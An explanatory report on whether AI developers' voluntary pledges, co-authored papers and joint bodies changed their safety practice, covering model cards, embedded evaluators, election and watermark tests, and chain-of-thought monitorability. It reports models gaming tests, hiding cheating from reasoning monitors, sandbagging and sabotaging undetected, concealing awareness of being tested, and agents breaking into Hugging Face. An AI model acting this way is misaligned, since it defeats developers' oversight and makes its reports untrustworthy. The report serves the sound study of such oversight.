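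OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models outperformed it on many benchmarks. The July 2023 White House text covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier, so OpenAI could skip the report without breaking that promise, though the omission would have disappointed anyone who expected a report on every important new model. xAI had less of an excuse with Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, because it had signed the Seoul commitments, though not the White House ones. The Grok 4 model card is dated 20 August, but TIME was still reporting on 29 August that none had appeared. Meta published its Llama 4 card on time, but Nolan found it about as brief as Google's first attempt.

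Practice had improved by the end of 2025, when Google, OpenAI and xAI were all publishing model cards on the day they launched a major model. For 2026, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, lists cards for recent models from every leading American developer. These include xAI's Grok 4.6 in August and, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The index gives months rather than days, so it would not show a two-week delay. It also cannot show a model released without a card. OpenAI now reports on updates as well as new models. Its card of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers attempts to trick the models, their behaviour with users under 18, and whether they obey restrictions.

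It is doubtful how much of this improvement the pledges caused. Three of the nine developers in the index (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Thinking Machines) publish model cards even though they signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Model cards were also proposed in 2019, well before either pledge. The pledges did, however, allow journalists and lawmakers to accuse Google of breaking a promise. The resulting embarrassment may explain why Google published the Gemini 3 Pro card promptly, but so may the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, between the two releases.

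A model card published promptly can still contain little about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered technical categories, while often fewer than half covered the categories most critical to safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined models that anyone can download and found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly its developer documented it. The presence of safety terms varied by developer instead, and many safety sections offered only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content. Counting terms can't distinguish such a warning from a serious evaluation, so the counts probably understate the gaps.

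### What government testers were given

Developers first promised early access to the British government. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to models for safety research. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, a larger group that included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI backed a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before and after release. The plan did not specify how long before release testers would get a model or what they could do with it.

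Progress was slow at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to access before release. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Two months later, Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. They cautioned that they had limited time and resources for the tests.

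The first well-documented test under the Bletchley promise came about seven months after the promise was made, and practice has not been uniform. Google DeepMind was ahead of its competitors on testing in early 2024, but a year later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the British institute had seen it. In the United States, Axios reported 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with testing agreements to at least five.

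Each of these agreements is between one company and one government, so they are weak evidence of whether joint statements work. Developers also have their own reasons to let a government test their models. Officials know things about nuclear and biological weapons that a company can't legally find out, and a company that has cooperated is in a better position when those officials write rules. Bletchley may have helped by making it normal for governments to ask. But the long wait in Britain suggests that companies acted once an institute had staff, methods and a specific agreement to offer them, rather than when they endorsed the plan.

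### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a model in its final form shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, at a much earlier stage of development than any pre-release test. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors the models it uses internally, which a tester who sees only the finished model can't examine. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument.

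Amodei's September 2026 offer of employee-like access was meant to deal with this. Evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The two men made matching promises but did not sign a joint statement. Both companies signed the White House accord later that month, but its passage on outside auditors does not cover employee-like access.

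More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations soon set out what such access should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, asks for five things:

- Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and should control what they write.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
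- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited process for redacting information such as trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators should see what senior employees doing the same work can see, and be able to talk to staff one to one.

By early December, both companies had put something in place.

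| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Access | "Employee-like" for METR | Selected models, records and staff |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may ask for redactions; Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

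Anthropic moved first and went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR sent a team of six and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. But Anthropic has considerable power over the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to take METR's word for what the missing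 evidence means.

When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, it had already used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The September promise extended a practice that Anthropic had found acceptable. Accenture is a harder choice to defend, because the consulting firm announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and the open letter asks companies to avoid evaluators that have other significant business with them.

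OpenAI's programme is much more restricted. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Starting in early December, Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

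Apollo Research has more time, with a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them or over their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo can say publicly what it was unable to examine, but it can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

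METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz, who notes a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

Critics focused on the evaluators' contact with staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), only employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance may talk freely to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, added that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages, and that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that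 evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has plausibly kept its promise under the accord but not the much stronger one that Altman made on 12 September. The published terms support his conclusion. Anthropic has kept more of its promise, although the redactions limit what the public learns from it.

Altman endorsed the idea in direct response to Amodei, so one company's public promise seems to have influenced its rival's. But NPR points out that Altman was speaking shortly after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field, and OpenAI would have been under pressure to give outsiders access whatever Anthropic did. Less credit is due to the accord, since Altman had already promised more than it required.

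### Election deception and the Munich accord

Testers don't need any of this access to find out how a product responds to requests it should refuse. They can write a list of forbidden requests, submit them and count the failures. Such a test can show that a safeguard doesn't work, even if the company's documents describe it accurately and its engineers believe in it. Testers can also credit a company for a good safeguard it never wrote about.

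Elections were an obvious time to test released models. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty technology companies signed an accord against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI, TikTok and X. They promised to assess their models for this risk, work on ways to mark AI-generated content, try to detect deceptive material on their platforms and deal with it appropriately, and tell the public what they were doing. The accord covered audio, video and images that convincingly fake a candidate or election official, or that mislead people about how to vote. It did not cover written text, so a chatbot that gave the wrong date for an election did not violate the accord.

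The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested four image generators less than three weeks later. It gave each one 40 requests for election disinformation, such as pictures of ballots in a dustbin. The tools complied in 41% of the 160 tests. Midjourney, the only one whose developer had not signed, complied most often, at 65%. These figures imply that the other three, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI, complied about a third of the time on average.

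The 30-point gap between signatories and a non-signatory has better explanations than the accord. Three weeks is very little time to change a product. OpenAI had announced in January, a month before Munich, that its image generator would refuse to depict real people, including candidates. Microsoft's tool ran on OpenAI's model, so the two results are not independent. With only 40 requests per tool, each score would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way even if the requests were a random sample. The campaigners chose the requests to expose weaknesses, so the 41% does not show how often ordinary users obtained such images.

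To isolate the accord's effect, someone would have had to send the same requests to the same tools in January 2024 and again that autumn, including tools from companies that signed and companies that did not. Even then, a developer that strengthened its filters in the summer might have been responding to the campaigners' report rather than to its promise.

Evidence from later in the year is mostly about outcomes. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the November election. Meta said that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections. Outsiders could not check either figure. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 political uses of AI from elections around the world in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive.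 They also argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. If demand for such fakes was low, their scarcity that year is weak evidence that the accord worked.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal and policy institute in New York, reviewed the signatories' record in February 2025 and criticised the accord they had signed in Munich for having no means of holding them to account. The accord covered only the elections of 2024, so a deceptive video from the American midterms of 2026 can't be a breach of it, though it may show that the problem has persisted or grown.

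### Whether marks reach the viewer

Both the Munich accord and the White House commitments relied on marking AI-generated content. Companies did worse on this promise in tests of their products than in the audit of their documents.

In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators. Only 38% added an adequate mark that software can read, and 18% added a visible label. Many of the 50 are small services built on another developer's model, so the figures measure the market rather than the companies that made promises. They also show that content from a signatory's model can easily reach the public unmarked if a smaller firm sells access to the model and doesn't pass the mark on.

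A mark also has to remain intact when the file is uploaded to a social network, and the network has to show it. In 2025 Indicator, a publication on digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. In October of that year, The Washington Post uploaded one fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers in any way that it was artificial. One video is a tiny sample, but the result is consistent with Indicator's larger test.

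Responsibility is hard to assign in these cases because a developer's White House commitment was to mark what its own systems produce, not to ensure that other companies display the mark. OpenAI could keep that promise even if viewers on seven of the eight platforms never saw the mark. Checking OpenAI's documents, or even the original file, would confirm that it kept the promise, but only a test that follows the video to the viewer would show how little that achieved.

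Determined users can also remove marks. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that partly altering an image can be enough, and that anyone who runs an open model can edit the marking step out of the code. Marks that are harder to remove tend to be easier to copy onto other images, which could make a genuine photograph look artificial. A company may therefore fail a test of marking because it has neglected its promise or because the problem is unsolved, and testers can't tell which from the failure rate alone.

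### Child safety, where outsiders can't test

In April 2024, two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, persuaded leading AI companies to adopt principles for preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Thorn (2025) lists eleven companies that had signed by March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised, among other things, to keep such material out of their training data. Meta (2024) accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate", which gives it wide discretion over when to apply them.

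Each company agreed to publish its progress, which is unusual for a pledge of this kind. The organisers recommended reporting every three months, but only three small companies, Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, accepted that schedule, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design* progress report for November 2024 to January 2025. The others chose annual reports, and Thorn presented the first annual update in October 2025, a year and a half after the signing. Thorn staff write up the information that the companies supply about their own progress. Thorn knows the subject better than almost anyone, but it is assessing an initiative that it founded.

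An independent product test would be the natural remedy for this weakness, but producing such images is a crime in the United States, even to test a safeguard. Kale and colleagues, who include Thorn staff, explain that hotlines may hold the material to process reports but may not generate it. Police forces may test models, but they often lack the money or technical expertise. Developers test with harmless substitutes or, in some cases, avoid testing.

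Tests with substitutes can show whether a promised safeguard is likely to be enough. Companies can reduce the risk by filtering adult material out of their training data, so that a model never learns to combine it with images of children. Kale and colleagues tested this approach using hair colour and glasses as substitutes. They trained image models on pictures of people with one feature or the other but never both, and the models could still produce the combination. Even when the number of pictures with glasses was cut from thousands to 64, one model produced the combination in about 9% of attempts. A company could therefore filter its data carefully, as the pledge suggests, and still have a model that can produce sexual images of children.

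Kale and colleagues also checked what 14 popular image and video generators disclose. Nine had a public model card, and only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models covered this kind of material. The researchers warn that a company may have safeguards it doesn't describe. Six of the models came from developers on Thorn's list of signatories. All six had a card, compared with three of the other eight. Two of the six, DALL-E 3 and Stability AI's SDXL, came out before the pledge. Of the four released afterwards, the two Sora models have cards that cover this material, while the cards for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 do not. Both companies had signed the same principles, so something other than signing must explain the difference.

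Figures on the harm don't show whether the signatories kept their pledge either. The American hotline received more than 440,000 reports of AI-related child exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024, according to Kale and colleagues. Much of the increase may reflect more abuse, and offenders often use open models that no signatory controls. But companies that search their training data and users' uploads more thoroughly, as they promised, will also find and report more. Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions test, under secure conditions, whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. Until governments do, outsiders will have to judge this pledge mainly by what the signatories report about themselves.

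## Whether co-authored papers changed laboratory practice

A co-authored paper does not commit the researchers' employers to anything, but it could still change what those employers do. It can name a problem that staff had noticed but had no word for. It can also provide a way to measure the problem, so that people can see when it gets worse and ask why. An employee who wants to delay or alter a project can cite the paper in a meeting, which carries more weight if senior colleagues and people at rival companies wrote it. In a stag hunt, such a citation might be enough to persuade a manager that competitors would hold back too.

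Any change in laboratory practice would happen mostly inside the companies, and outsiders see only traces of it, such as a new measurement in a model card or an admitted mistake. The best case to study is a July 2025 paper on the written reasoning of AI models, because its requests were specific enough to look for in later documents.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this text can reveal what a model is doing. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only through the words the model has written. To do a task that needs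 a long series of steps, a model must therefore write some of them down, much as most people need paper to multiply two large numbers.

Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the score depends only on the result, making the written reasoning look good does not raise it. Models that were about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack". A second AI system, called a monitor, can read this text and raise an alarm.

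Training against a model's reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable sign of cheating. Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 programming tasks and mentions it in 18 of them. If the developer lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can recover its score by cheating less or by mentioning it less. It might then cheat on 15 tasks and mention it in three, so mentions would fall by five-sixths but cheating by only a quarter.

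A model's written reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody penalises it. Rewarding answers that look good may affect the reasoning, since the model produces both in much the same way. Heavy training on results alone may cause the reasoning to drift from ordinary English. New designs may let a model take many steps without writing anything. Even at its best, the written reasoning is incomplete, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a model could do its harmful reasoning outside the written text.

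### What the paper asked developers to do

Twenty-five of the 41 authors worked at competing developers: eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta, Amazon and Magic. None worked at xAI. Some were senior enough to act on their own advice, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. A note on the first page says that the authors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their institutions. Korbak and colleagues asked developers of frontier models to do three things:

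1. Develop good tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.
2. Publish the results in model cards once credible tests exist, along with the methods and their limitations.
3. Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. If it released a model with a new design whose reasoning nobody could monitor, it might explain that decision in the model card.

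They did not ask developers to promise never to train on the reasoning. They thought a firm promise might rule out better safety methods, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a much better-behaved model. The third request is therefore very hard to violate, because a company that considers a bad result and releases the model anyway has still complied.

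### Work that began before July 2025

OpenAI was already working on monitoring models' reasoning four months before the joint paper. In March 2025, its researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. In one trick, the model ended the tests early so that it seemed to pass. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating. They urged developers not to train hard against the reasoning.

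Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025) examined whether models' written reasoning was honest. The researchers put hints in questions and looked for cases where the model changed its answer to match. According to Naru News, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.

The joint paper's first apparent result was probably a practice that OpenAI was already adopting when its researchers helped write the paper. AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5 described monitoring the model's reasoning in everyday use, which no leading developer had explicitly reported doing before. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, only weeks after the paper came out, so it must have designed the monitoring earlier.

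### Measuring and reporting monitorability

Researchers soon took up the first request. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) appeared three months after the joint paper and cites it as a motive. It proposes easy-to-run measures of whether the reasoning is readable and whether it covers the steps that matter. OpenAI developed its own monitorability score and also began to measure controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning. A low controllability score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide things in it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to include this measure.

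OpenAI then began reporting both measures routinely. Its cards for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July each have a section on monitorability and another on controllability. No other developer in the table is known to have reported the two scores as regularly.

| Developer | Authors on the paper | What it has published about monitorability | What it has disclosed about training on reasoning |
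|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | Scores for monitorability and controllability in successive model cards | Accidental grading of reasoning in several models |
| Anthropic | 5 | Evidence of suspicions that a model did not write down | Accidental exposure of reasoning in at least three models |
| Google DeepMind | 11 | Effect of a penalty on reasoning in one small training run | The same accidental penalty, and a policy against such penalties |
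| Meta | 1 | None known | None known |
| xAI | 0 | None known | None known |

The blanks for Meta and xAI are weak evidence, since either company could measure monitorability without publishing the result. xAI (2025) published its Grok 4 card the month after the paper, too soon for the paper to have influenced it much.

Anthropic has put more effort into reading a model's internal calculations, and one of its findings shows why reading the model's written text isn't enough. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, these methods indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but had not written this down.

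Google's reporting has expanded. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google called its approach to misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, "exploratory". Eleven months later, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included a full alignment assessment. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had been unusually good at controlling its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. By his comparison, the model still scored higher than any current one.

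### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported its first seriously bad result. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Forkast reported that its controllability score rose from 16.1% to 60.9% and called this an improvement, but OpenAI considers a low score safer.

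OpenAI released Astra anyway. It defended the decision by reporting that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that the worst findings came from tests in which people had told the model to hide. It also used considerable computing power to extend its monitoring to every external use in which the model operates tools. The overview calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program".

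Part of the dispute concerned the model's design. Fortune (2026) cited a report by the technology publication The Information that Astra used "recurrent depth", which runs the model's internal results through the same layers repeatedly. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this kind of design because it allows more steps of reasoning between written words. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, said the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning readable.

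Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 paper, and TNW (2026) noted that it was unusual for both sides of such an argument to have agreed in writing on what should happen next. They had agreed on less than that suggests, because Greenblatt could cite the paper's warning about new designs, while Pachocki could cite its advice that developers weigh monitorability against other considerations.

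OpenAI clearly met the second request, and it published a result that made its new flagship look worse. Its record on the third is mixed. The 2025 paper had suggested explaining such design decisions in the model card, but the safety overview doesn't mention recurrent depth, so the public learned about it from the press. OpenAI also told Axios that it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often. That sounds like the situation in which a developer might go back to an earlier version, but the overview doesn't mention whether OpenAI considered it.

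If Pachocki is right that OpenAI held back on recurrent depth, the company may have given up some capability to keep the reasoning readable. That would be the best evidence in this case that concern about monitorability led a developer to make a substantial sacrifice. But it rests on OpenAI's word, and it would not show that the joint paper was responsible, because OpenAI had its own research and a practical reason to care. Investigators relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, told Gizmodo that losing those records "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

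### Accidental training on written reasoning

Three developers have now disclosed that they trained on written reasoning by mistake. Google's account gives the clearest measurement of the harm. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They gave this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anca Dragan also co-authored the 2025 paper.

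Google's safety report, in the longer passage Cheng quotes, describes how the researchers tried to isolate the cause. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google stopped letting the grader see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same. The first result comes from a single small run that wasn't used in any released model, so the effect may differ in size in other models, but its direction matches what OpenAI found in its 2025 experiments.

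Anthropic made the mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the company's own disclosures. A technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error affected a tiny fraction of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood estimates that someone who knew what to look for could have found the larger error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random examples.

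An older case suggests that Anthropic's attitude changed. Graders also had access to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but the company seems not to have decided then whether it wanted to avoid this. By 2026 it was calling the same thing an error. The joint paper, which five Anthropic researchers helped write, came out in between. But OpenAI had already recommended the same restraint in March 2025, and Redwood says that preserving monitorability was still not a top priority at Anthropic, whose risk reports did not rely on it much. The paper evidently did not prompt Anthropic to check its training environments.

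OpenAI found its own mistakes by building a system that automatically detects when training grades a model's chain of thought, and running it on past models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the findings. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled about 1.5% of training attempts. OpenAI reported that seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the grader's scores, and that the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant.

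Redwood mostly accepted this and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. It thought a subtler kind of damage was possible but unlikely. If the model occasionally revealed a wish for power in its reasoning, and the grader marked down only those attempts, the model could learn to leave out that subject without any change in its overall score. Developers would then lose the evidence they most needed. Redwood also warned against focusing too much on these accidents, because training a new model on an older model's outputs might harm monitorability more.

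These disclosures show that all three companies now regard training on reasoning as a risk worth investigating, which goes beyond shared wording. Redwood's staff are not detached observers, because two of them signed the 2025 paper. But they praised OpenAI for showing them a draft and adding information they had requested. Neither the paper nor any of the pledges required OpenAI to do this.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

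In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more directly by each running its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

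A rival's tests are useful because a developer may unintentionally train its models to do well on the tests it knows. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models. It found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially in their responses to attempted misuse. Models from both companies tended somewhat towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. According to VentureBeat, both sets of tests suggested that reasoning models resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards better than ordinary chat models did. Anthropic's favorable findings about o3 and o4-mini are more believable because it had little to gain by praising a competitor's models.

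A change that followed is much harder to find. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so it would have replaced GPT-4o with a better model regardless. Both companies also had other reasons to reduce sycophancy. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) notes that users were complaining about it at the time. Neither company is known to have credited the exercise with a specific change to a model.

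Anthropic hoped the exercise would help "establish production-ready best practices", but the two companies do not appear to have published a second round by December 2026. They have since turned to independent evaluators such as METR, so neither has to give a competitor access to its unreleased models. Their researchers still write papers together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December, has one co-author from each company and studies which training pressures make unwanted traits more common. It includes the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of its authors' institutions.

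### The afterlife of "Concrete Problems" and the 2022 practices

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has had ten years to influence laboratories, and its vocabulary is widely used. The 2016 paper used the term "reward hacking" for the kind of cheating found in all the studies of written reasoning above. Google reports testing for it in its latest safety report, under the name "specification gaming". Leading models still do it, so having a common name for the problem has not given developers a solution.

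The research on scalable oversight had a larger practical effect. In 2017 two of the paper's authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, joined colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind in publishing a method for training a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. Developers across the industry later used versions of that method to turn language models into helpful assistants. But the method also made products that people wanted to buy, so its adoption is weak evidence that a paper can lead a company to act against its commercial interests.

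The agenda spread through people as much as through the text. Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later helped found Anthropic. John Schulman, the 2016 paper's co-author from OpenAI, endorsed the 2025 paper while at Thinking Machines. Anthropic would probably have worked on these problems even if its founders had never published a list of them.

Citations and shared terms are poor evidence of changed conduct, because a company can cite a paper or use a term like "monitorability" in a report without letting it affect a release. Shared terms do help outsiders. Cheng could not have compared Google's models with OpenAI's if nobody had defined controllability and built a test for it. A company gives better evidence when it publishes an unflattering result it could have withheld, or forgoes a technique. OpenAI's report on Astra is an example of the first, and its limit on recurrent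 depth may be an example of the second.

The practices that Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs recommended in 2022 have also been adopted unevenly. Nearly all the companies that signed the White House commitments now publish rules of use, but far fewer report safety evaluations. It is unclear whether the 2022 recommendations led to the White House pledge or both reflected what careful companies already did. None of the eight White House commitments matches the 2022 advice on decent working conditions for people who review model outputs.

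## Joint organisations and shared work

Rival AI developers can sign a letter or co-author a paper without spending much money or telling one another anything important. Coordination is more believable when they fund a shared organisation, reveal things they would normally keep secret, or give up an advantage. They have funded shared organisations since 2016, and in 2025 six of them agreed on a system for sharing sensitive safety information. It is much harder to find a case of one company giving up an advantage because a rival did the same.

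### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

The two main joint organisations differ most in whom they admit. The Partnership on AI began with large technology companies but soon opened to universities, charities and media organisations, and gave nonprofits and companies equal numbers of board seats. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that build frontier models. Its executive director named its six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026).

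| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | September 2016 | July 2023 |
| Members | More than 100 organisations of many kinds | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Money and staff | Company contributions and grants; a small permanent staff | Company contributions; a small permanent staff; a research fund of just over $10 million, partly from philanthropists |
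| Power over members | None; its guidance is voluntary | None known; sharing is voluntary |
| Main outputs | A database of AI incidents; guidance on synthetic media and on releasing models | Technical reports, research grants and an information-sharing agreement |
| Departures | Baidu and Access Now, both in 2020 | None known |

The most direct evidence on whether the Partnership changed its members comes from Access Now, a digital-rights group that resigned in October 2020. Access Now said it had not found that the Partnership influenced the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It had been a member itself and had no commercial interest. But it also wanted to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which companies selling such systems were unlikely to accept, so its standard for influence was high.

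The Partnership later came closer to checking what its members did. When it published guidance on synthetic media in 2023, supporters including Adobe, OpenAI and TikTok agreed to write case studies of how they applied it. But the companies wrote about themselves and could choose a case that made them look good.

The Forum's four founders promised the White House on 21 July 2023 to establish or join a forum for sharing safety standards, and they announced this one five days later. Five days is too short for four competitors to set up an organisation, so they must have been planning it when they signed. Its launch is therefore weak evidence that the promise changed what they did. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender suspected that the companies wanted to regulate themselves to avoid regulation by others.

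The founders' spending on joint safety research is too small to show whether they care about more than their reputation. Together with several philanthropists, they put just over $10 million into a fund for this research, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment.

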